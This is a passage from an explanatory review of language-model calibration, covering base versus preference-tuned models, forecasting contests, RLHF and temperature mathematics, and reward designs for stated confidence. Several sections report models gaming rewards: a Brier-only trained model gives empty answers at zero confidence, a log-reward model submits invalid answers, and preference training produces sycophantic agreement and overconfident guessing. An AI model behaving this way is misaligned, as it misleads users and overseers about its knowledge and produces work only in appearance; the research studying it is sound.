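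The base models were underconfident and the tuned models were overconfident. The base models' scores clustered around 50 percent, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 100 percent. The base version of Llama 3 70B was on average 7 points less confident in its preferred answer than its accuracy warranted, and the tuned version was 22 points too confident. The researchers also varied how many facts they gave Mixtral 8x7B, starting with only birthplace and race. The base model's scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 6 points, compared with 16 to 41 points for the tuned model. Both versions were appropriately less confident with fewer facts, but the tuned model's scores still tended toward 0 or 100 percent.

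Cruz and colleagues repeated the test with four other questions. Averaging their published calibration errors over the eight base and nine tuned models gives these figures:

| Question | Base, letters | Base, stated | Tuned, letters | Tuned, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Employed | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Moved home in the past year | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
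| Commute over 20 minutes | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Public health insurance | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Stated probabilities were better calibrated than letter probabilities on every question in the tuned models, but not consistently in the base models. They usually ranked people slightly less well, probably because they take only a few different values, which produces many ties.

The evidence that tuning increases the size of the error is weaker than the evidence that it changes the direction. For income, two tuned Gemma models from Google predicted a high income for almost everyone and account for most of the increase in error. Without the Gemma models, the average error is 0.21 for the base models and 0.23 for their tuned versions.

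A low calibration error can also be misleading. The base models did best on commutes, where the two answers split 56 to 44, so scores near 50 percent could not be far off on average. The probabilities that language models assigned to the answer letters had an AUC of at most 0.58 for predicting who had moved home, compared with 0.74 for XGBoost. These probabilities carried little information about who had moved, even though some of the models were well calibrated.

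### Why the base models stayed near 50 percent

Part of the cause may be that the researchers corrected for letter preference by averaging the probabilities from both assignments of the letters to the answers. Suppose a model's information justifies a 20 percent chance of a high income (odds of 1 to 4), but its preference for the letter A multiplies the odds of "A" by 20. When A stands for the high income, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83 percent. When B does, they become 1 to 80, or 1.2 percent. The average is 42 percent. For someone whose chance should be 80 percent, the same calculation gives 58 percent. Averaging removes the overall lean towards A but pulls every score towards 50 percent, without changing which person ranks higher. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would have recovered the original 20 and 80 percent.

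The answer letters can't be the whole explanation, because the base models' average error on income was no lower with stated probabilities, which involve no letters. Both kinds of prompt may have been unfamiliar to the models. The prompts included no worked examples, and Kadavath and colleagues found that without examples, their models' probability for "True" also tended to stay near 50 percent.

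The prompts' unfamiliarity would explain why training had not corrected the scores. The scores already ranked people well, so spreading them out would have lowered the log loss on text like these prompts, but survey records rewritten as exam questions are presumably rare in pretraining data. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts calibration on the kind of text a model was trained to predict, so the census result is consistent with base models being well calibrated on trivia.

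A third possibility is that ordinary text doesn't contain population rates in a form that models learn. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models against ten sources of US statistics on subjects such as health, jobs, crime and drug use, including the 2023 census survey. The models did poorly overall, and the researchers conclude that models do not naturally absorb such statistics.

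One of their two methods is to ask a model questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and compare the distribution of its answers with the real rate. But a model can have the exact rate and still always give the more common answer, as Wagner and Abend's best guesser does with the coin. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, especially if the model is tuned.

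In the closest repeat of the census study, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used the same software on 31 datasets from areas such as finance, medicine and transport. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the median AUCs were 0.72 and 0.71 respectively. Performance varied so much between questions about the same dataset that success on one question did little to predict success on another.

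Ren and colleagues found a different error from the census study's overconfidence. On many datasets, a model's scores were consistently too high or consistently too low, even when it ranked people well. Reporting bias could cause this if it multiplied the odds by the same factor in every case and so left the ranking unchanged, as in the ferry example. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and all four of their models had been post-trained, which could also have shifted the scores.

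Newer models can state well-calibrated rates when the prompt contains relevant data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks from descriptions of other agents and those agents' success rates. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This shows that the models can estimate rates from evidence in the prompt, not that they learned the rates in pretraining.

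### Coins and random numbers

A fair coin has a known probability of 50 percent for heads. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model gave "heads" the higher probability. The researchers then stated in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads. The base models still gave heads roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated figure. Tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the figure was close to 0 or 100 percent. In a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

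Showing the models a series of flips worked much better than stating the rate. A forecaster whose starting belief is worth $a$ heads and $b$ tails, and who then sees $k$ heads in $n$ flips, should forecast heads with probability

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

If the starting belief counts as having already seen seven heads and three tails, the first forecast is a 70 percent chance of heads. After 20 flips with four heads, it falls to 11/30, or about 37 percent. The models' probabilities moved in broadly this way. Three flips brought them noticeably closer to the right rate, but 100 flips didn't close the gap completely. The formula fitted the models' probabilities better when it gave older flips less weight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from the models' starting beliefs rather than from how they updated.

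In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama 3 answered "heads" all 660 times when researchers told it to flip a coin at temperatures from 0 to 1. The paper reports a similar habit in people, who begin more than 80 percent of the coin sequences they make up with heads.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models came much closer to choosing all eleven numbers equally often. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick when asked for a random number. The base models also answered 7 most often, but by a smaller margin, so the preference may have begun in pretraining and grown afterwards.

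West and Potts also asked the models for ten numbers in a row. A random process produces a list without repeats only about once in 650 attempts, but lists without repeats were the most common result for every tuned model. The base models repeated numbers about as often as a random process does.

The preferences for heads and for 7 fit the view that token probabilities describe what people write, but the base models' failure to use a stated bias fits it less well. Someone who has just written that a coin lands on heads 20 percent of the time will presumably write "tails" more often than usual, so those small models were probably poor predictors of both text and coin flips in this setting.

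### Events after the training cutoff

A model can't have read the result of an election held after its developers collected the training text. If its forecasts are good, it must have learned something that carries over to new events, such as how often incumbents win. It could still be following what writers expected to happen.

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about the war in Ukraine using 111 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Of these, 65 asked whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date. Given only each question's description and recent prices, three models put the chance of Russian capture an average of 2.0 points above the market price. After the researchers added English-language news, traders' comments and other material, the gap grew to 3.4 points. When the added material raised a forecast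 of capture, the change was in the wrong direction, judged against market prices, 64 to 72 percent of the time.

A fourth model, whose training data extended past the outcomes, made such errors just as often, which suggests that the added text caused them. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias. The market itself overestimated the chance of Russian gains by 3.5 points, so the news probably biased the models more than these figures indicate. However, consistent bias accounted for only 2 to 9 percent of the squared error, so most of the error had other causes.

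The best forecasting systems now perform about as well as expert human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On yes-or-no questions, its score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. This is a difference in log loss, but the scored event is the event itself, not a token. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores, where zero would be a tie:

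| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms, and −0.26 means about 0.3 percent less. The summer gap was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, and six of the top ten, when Wilson ranked people and bots together. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing good bots matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, comparing AI models with people who have outstanding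 forecasting records.

These results show that systems built on language models can track the world well enough to forecast it, but they don't isolate the effect of log loss. The systems use post-trained models, search the news, and often combine several attempts. They also submit probabilities the models write out, not the probabilities they assign to tokens. Pretraining presumably supplies much of the systems' knowledge, but the contests don't measure its contribution.

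Token probabilities can also be used to make forecasts. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that gives a model relevant news and then converts the values the model returns into final probabilities, using a curve fitted to events with known outcomes. The system was tested on only 72 forecasts, and it relies on search and the fitted curve as well as token probabilities.

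None of these forecasting results comes from a base model working alone. A direct test would give a base model, without search or further training, the openings of reports written after its training cutoff and score the probabilities it assigned to the outcomes. Weather logs and football results would suit this test because they are complete and accurate. Comparing the model with a forecaster who used only past frequencies would show whether it had learned more than how often each result appears.

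## What training on human preferences does to calibration

Most people use models that developers have trained further on human preferences. In RLHF, a separate reward model scores each answer, and the score doesn't depend on the probability the language model gave that answer.

Suppose the reward is 1 if a rater approves of an answer and 0 otherwise, and that six raters in ten approve only of "arthritis" while the other four approve only of "nothing". The average reward is then the same as under the improper scoring rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened, so the model gets the highest average reward by always answering "arthritis".

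### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the earlier model gives to answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the new model gives it, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $\pi$, define the distribution

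$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The proof for log loss used the same fact to show that the best report is the text distribution. The optimum here is the earlier model's distribution, reweighted towards answers that earn high rewards.

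Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70 percent on each of a group of questions, and is right on 70 percent of them. Each question has one alternative answer, the top answer earns a reward 1 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then raises the odds of the top answer from 7/3 to $7/3 \times e^{2}$, or about 17.2, which is a probability of 94.5 percent. The top answer is still right only 70 percent of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 24.5 percentage points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability would exceed 99.99 percent.

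A reward model could well favour the language model's top answer. As Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, explain, developers typically build the reward model from the instruction-tuned language model, so both may rate the same answers as plausible. In the extreme case, the reward follows the base model's log-probability, $r(y) = c\ln p(y)$, and the optimum becomes

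$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}.$$

If $c/\beta$ is 1.5, this raises the odds to the power 2.5. The odds of the 70 percent answer go from 7/3 to about 8.3, so its probability rises to 89 percent.

### What a change of temperature can undo

A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 2.5 therefore exactly undoes the power of 2.5 and turns 89 percent back into 70. The same setting works for every question, so an answer that had risen from 55 percent to 62 would return to 55. This is exact for one-token answers, but in a longer answer, changing the temperature at each token isn't quite the same as raising the probability of the whole answer to a power.

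Adjusting the temperature can't undo the effect of rewarding a model for sounding sure. For example, a model might end each answer with either "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure". Before preference training, it writes "I'm certain" 70 percent of the time on easy questions and 30 percent of the time on hard ones. If "I'm certain" earns a reward 1 higher than "I'm not sure" on every question, and $\beta$ is again 0.5, training raises these figures to 94.5 and 76 percent. A temperature of about 3.4 brings the figure for easy questions back to 70 percent, but the figure for hard questions falls only to 58 percent, still well above the original 30.

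No temperature could bring the second figure below 50 percent, because temperature never changes which option is more probable. The reward added 2 to the log odds on both kinds of question, whereas temperature divides the log odds. Undoing the reward's effect would require subtracting 2, and so knowing how much the raters had rewarded certainty.

### Measurements before and after

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint its histograms for multiple-choice questions with four lettered answers. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning weakened the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

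In a newer study, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also ran the tuned models both with and without the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Averaging their results over the six models gives these figures:

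| Version | Accuracy | ECE, answer letters | ECE, "True" probability | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Tuned, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Tuning improved accuracy but made all three measures of calibration worse. Most of the increase in error appeared without the chat format, which added a little more. The increase varied widely between models. Letter error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma model.

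Outsiders can't run this comparison on the leading closed models because the developers don't release the base versions. The developers also seldom publish calibration results of their own.

### Which stage of training does the damage

"Tuned" covers everything developers do after pretraining, including imitation of good answers, which still uses log loss. If the damage to calibration comes from the change of objective, imitation should cause less of it than training on preferences.

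*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this on three models: the 7-billion-parameter base model Mistral, a version trained to imitate good answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

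An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B to imitate responses from either Alpaca, a collection written by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. Calibration generally worsened with each of three passes through the data, and it worsened more with Alpaca. Reinforcement learning after the Alpaca training made no significant difference to calibration.

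This result doesn't contradict the theory of log loss, which concerns the whole distribution behind the training text. The OpenAssistant set is a small sample of that distribution, with about 11,000 examples, and a model that sees them three times can lower its training loss by becoming nearly certain of those particular responses. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was at first better calibrated than LLaMA itself, and its calibration got worse only in later passes. Zhu and colleagues also found that the Alpaca responses were much less varied than those written by the OpenAssistant volunteers.

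The finding about reinforcement learning is weaker. To save computation in that stage, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA greatly reduced the damage to calibration when they used it for imitation. Their reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings instead of people's, and the language model was already poorly calibrated when this stage began. Stronger training on human preferences could have a larger effect.

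*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three kinds of further training more directly, applying each to the same tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same data. The calibration error was 0.034 after imitation, which trains with log loss, and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. DPO showed a similar pattern to reinforcement learning. Qwen's developers had already used reinforcement learning on the starting model, so the log loss training seems to have undone some of the damage to calibration. However, the training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right. Log loss should produce good calibration under those conditions, but ordinary instruction tuning might not.

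*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every stage of post-training, including imitation, made the open model Olmo2 less well calibrated on trivia questions. Imitation can help or harm calibration, depending on the data. Reward training has no term that pulls token probabilities towards the frequency of correct answers, so any calibration that remains must come from earlier stages.

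### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Preference training can also make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users who are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding such agreement damages calibration. Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words that express certainty earned up to 0.5 more.

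After 750 training steps, the calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the starting model and 0.099 for a version that had learned to imitate correct trivia answers. The 0.006 increase over the starting model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not produce the collapse named in the paper's title.

This result is also only weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. The test questions contained no planted answers, so the test measured only whether the effect spread to ordinary questions. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts, which Sahoo attributes to instruction tuning. The starting model may therefore have already lost some of its calibration.

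### How well temperature works in practice

Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. A reward that roughly followed the base model's log-probabilities would produce this result, although other rewards could produce similar curves. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not fix.

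Later models gave mixed results. Tan and colleagues measured the confidence of three tuned models as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, then tried two corrections. The first applied a single temperature, chosen using labelled answers. The second, which needed no labels, used the average probability that the base model assigned to the tokens in the tuned model's answer.

| Model | Questions | ECE, tuned model | ECE, after temperature | ECE, base model's probabilities |
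|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Olmo2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Olmo2 7B | MMLU | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

A temperature correction nearly fixed Llama's calibration but barely improved Qwen's on MMLU, where the base model's probabilities were still well calibrated. Post-training had evidently done more than raise Qwen's probabilities to a power. Using the base model's probabilities isn't reliable either. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the base model's probabilities for Llama's answers still had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.05 after a temperature correction.

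A temperature also has to suit the questions. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose a single temperature using general instructions and responses instead of questions like those in the test. This lowered the error for Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They point out that few tokens in most responses carry an answer or a fact, so the best single temperature for the whole text may not suit those tokens. Adding a small network that chose a separate temperature for each token lowered the error to 0.125.

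### Probabilities that models state

Like Wagner and Abend's best guesser, a tuned model can put nearly all its token probability on one answer and still write that the answer is only 60 percent likely to be right. Evaluators can fairly compare the stated probability with the share of answers that are correct.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two kinds of probability in assistants of that time. To estimate the first, they drew ten answers to each question and counted how often the most common one came up. For the second, they asked the model for one guess or four, each with a probability of being right, and used the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the calibration errors for two of their five models. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

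| Model | Questions | Ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

Stated probabilities were usually better calibrated, especially when the model had to think of alternative answers first. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people. Claude 1 was an exception in several comparisons. Both models did worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

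The six open models' stated percentages had much larger errors than their letter probabilities, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies asked about different answers. Tian and colleagues asked a model about guesses it had just made. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and in the chat format they presented each as the model's own earlier response. When they presented the same answers as the user's, stated confidence was 18 points lower on average, and the calibration error fell by a similar amount. A model might therefore give a sensible probability for an answer it chose, but far too high a probability for a wrong answer that someone else wrote into its turn.

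A model that states its confidence poorly may still have the information it needs to state it well. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in the internal activity of base models that correspond to confidence. Shifting the tuned models' activity along the same directions changed their stated confidence in all three model families. The paper suggests that tuned models may keep the signal but fail to express it. The experiment shows that these directions still influence the output, but not that the signal along them is well calibrated.

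Stated probabilities from post-trained models can be good, as the best bots in the Metaculus contest showed, although those bots did not rely on a model alone.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models rate answers higher when they sound sure. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a score of 7 to 10 above the copy with a score of 0 to 3, whether the test marked the answer as the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer in a pair had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

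Language models trained with such rewards should state higher confidence, and they did in Leng and colleagues' comparisons. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained only to imitate good answers gave a wide range of confidence scores. After preference training, the scores clustered near the top of the scale.

The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on calibration error is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest when they write that it made calibration worse. The error fell in nine of their twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, which covered six sets of questions, each answered with and without written reasoning.

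A rise in accuracy explains the difference. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8 to 73.9 percent while the error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 percentage points, so average confidence rose from about 98.5 to 99.6 percent. The same sum gives a higher average confidence after reinforcement learning in all twelve comparisons.

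To fix this, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further, to prefer high confidence scores on preferred answers and low confidence scores on rejected ones. On the common-sense questions without written reasoning, this reduced the language model's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.121. However, the scores became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (the AUC fell from 0.58 to 0.56), so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. The method also treats preferred answers as deserving confidence, which is correct only when raters prefer true answers.

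### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers also want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

"I don't know" always scores 0. Every question has at least one response that would score 1, so at least one response must have some chance of being right, and its expected score equals that chance. For an unfamiliar birthday, guessing a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance scores.

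Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades responses from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer with some made-up details.

The proof identifies which behavior scores best on benchmarks, but does not show how much benchmarks influence training. Developers can reward abstention in their own training even if public benchmarks do not. But a model that abstained when unsure would rank below an otherwise identical model that guessed on those benchmarks.

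Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A response with probability $c$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing a birthday would lose almost 9 points on average. This rewards a model for knowing whether its confidence exceeds the threshold. It still does not reward an exact probability, since confidence levels of 91 and 99 percent lead to the same response.

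### From what writers say to what raters reward

Preference training can make a model's answers more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it led models to repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.1 to 46.5 percent when the model answered directly, but accuracy fell from 41.7 to 41.1 percent when it reasoned first.

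Under the formula for the optimum, a model can become more truthful while getting worse at predicting text. A base model that matches the pages about knuckles gives "nothing" a probability of 40 percent. If raters have read the medical evidence and the right answer earns 1 more in reward than the wrong one, that probability rises to 83 percent when $\beta$ is 0.5. The model's average loss on the original pages rises from 0.673 to 1.14 nats, but its answer about joints is now usually right. If the raters believe the myth instead, the probability of "arthritis" rises from 60 to 92 percent.

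The same training can damage calibration on other questions. Suppose a test has 10 questions about myths like this one, which well-informed raters correct, and 90 ordinary questions. On the ordinary questions, the base model gives its top answer 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time. Counting only top answers, the base model gets 63 right and has an ECE of 0.06, all of it from the myths. If the reward for the top answer on the ordinary questions is also higher by 1, the trained model gets 73 right, but its ECE is about 0.24. It now gives 94.5 percent to answers that are right 70 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent doesn't match how often those answers appear in the text either.

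How far the model moves towards the facts depends on what the raters know and whether they check its answers. For some tasks, developers replace the raters with a program that runs the model's code or checks its answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one. Those results don't depend on a rater's opinion, but a model graded only right or wrong still gets the highest expected reward by putting all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct.

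## Training methods that score claims about the world

A model graded only right or wrong gets no reward for tracking how likely its answer is to be right. Developers can change this by having the model state a probability with its answer and scoring that probability too. The probability's score depends on whether the answer is correct, instead of which word comes next. Wagner and Abend call a stated probability a "second-order prediction", because the model predicts a probability instead of an outcome.

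### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use reinforcement learning to train models to state such probabilities. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the second subtracts a Brier score. A correct answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10 percent confidence loses only 0.01.

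If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to state is the actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 30 percent chance earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

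The reward needs the right-or-wrong term because the Brier score alone doesn't favor correct answers. Under the Brier score, an honest answer has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. These answers were never correct, so the model was perfectly calibrated.

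### When a log score rewards a wrong answer

Log loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so it might seem to work just as well as the Brier score. If it has the same weight as correctness, the expected reward for an honest report is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A wrong answer scores 0 if the model assigns it zero probability of being correct. An even guess scores 0.5 − 0.693 on average, or about −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer scores higher.

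| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier version | Expected reward, log version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under the log version, an honest attempt is worth making only if its chance of being right is above about 65 percent. The model chooses the answer it will be scored on, so it can choose one whose correctness is easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because the document supplies the outcome.

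Damani and colleagues prove a general condition under which, at any stated confidence $q$, the penalty for a correct answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being correct. For the Brier score the difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, which is at most 1. For log loss it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. With log loss, making a correct answer worth 10 points would confine the problem to answers with less than about one chance in 8,000 of being right. A random guess at a birthday would then be worth making, but no finite number of points removes the problem completely.

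In a test designed to expose the flaw, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log version did this almost every time and was never right, while the one trained with the Brier version was right 34.4 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

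The log version didn't collapse on HotpotQA, a question set that requires facts from more than one paragraph. It was right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether a model learns to exploit the flaw depends on the data and the model's size.

### How well the combined reward works

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. In a third of the questions they left out one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and in another third they left out both. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

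| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.69, so the model hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy every time. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

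The researchers trained the separate classifier, a second language model, with log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Log loss is safe here because the classifier doesn't choose the answers.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some sets of these questions, the model's average confidences in incompatible answers to the same question added up to more than 100 percent. Results also varied between models. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, had a calibration error of 0.23 on HotpotQA after training with the combined reward, compared with 0.36 after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

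Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written discussion of doubts. Without that discussion, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was asked to write such a discussion, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Confidence targets

The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks reward honest confidence more coarsely. A wrong answer carries a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds $t$. India's engineering entrance exam similarly deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

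Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question. One model can then score best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated value. If the threshold is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a model that guesses more or one that abstains more scores better. They also want to add these thresholds to benchmarks on which developers already compete, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, because a separate hallucination test would leave the other benchmarks still rewarding guesses.

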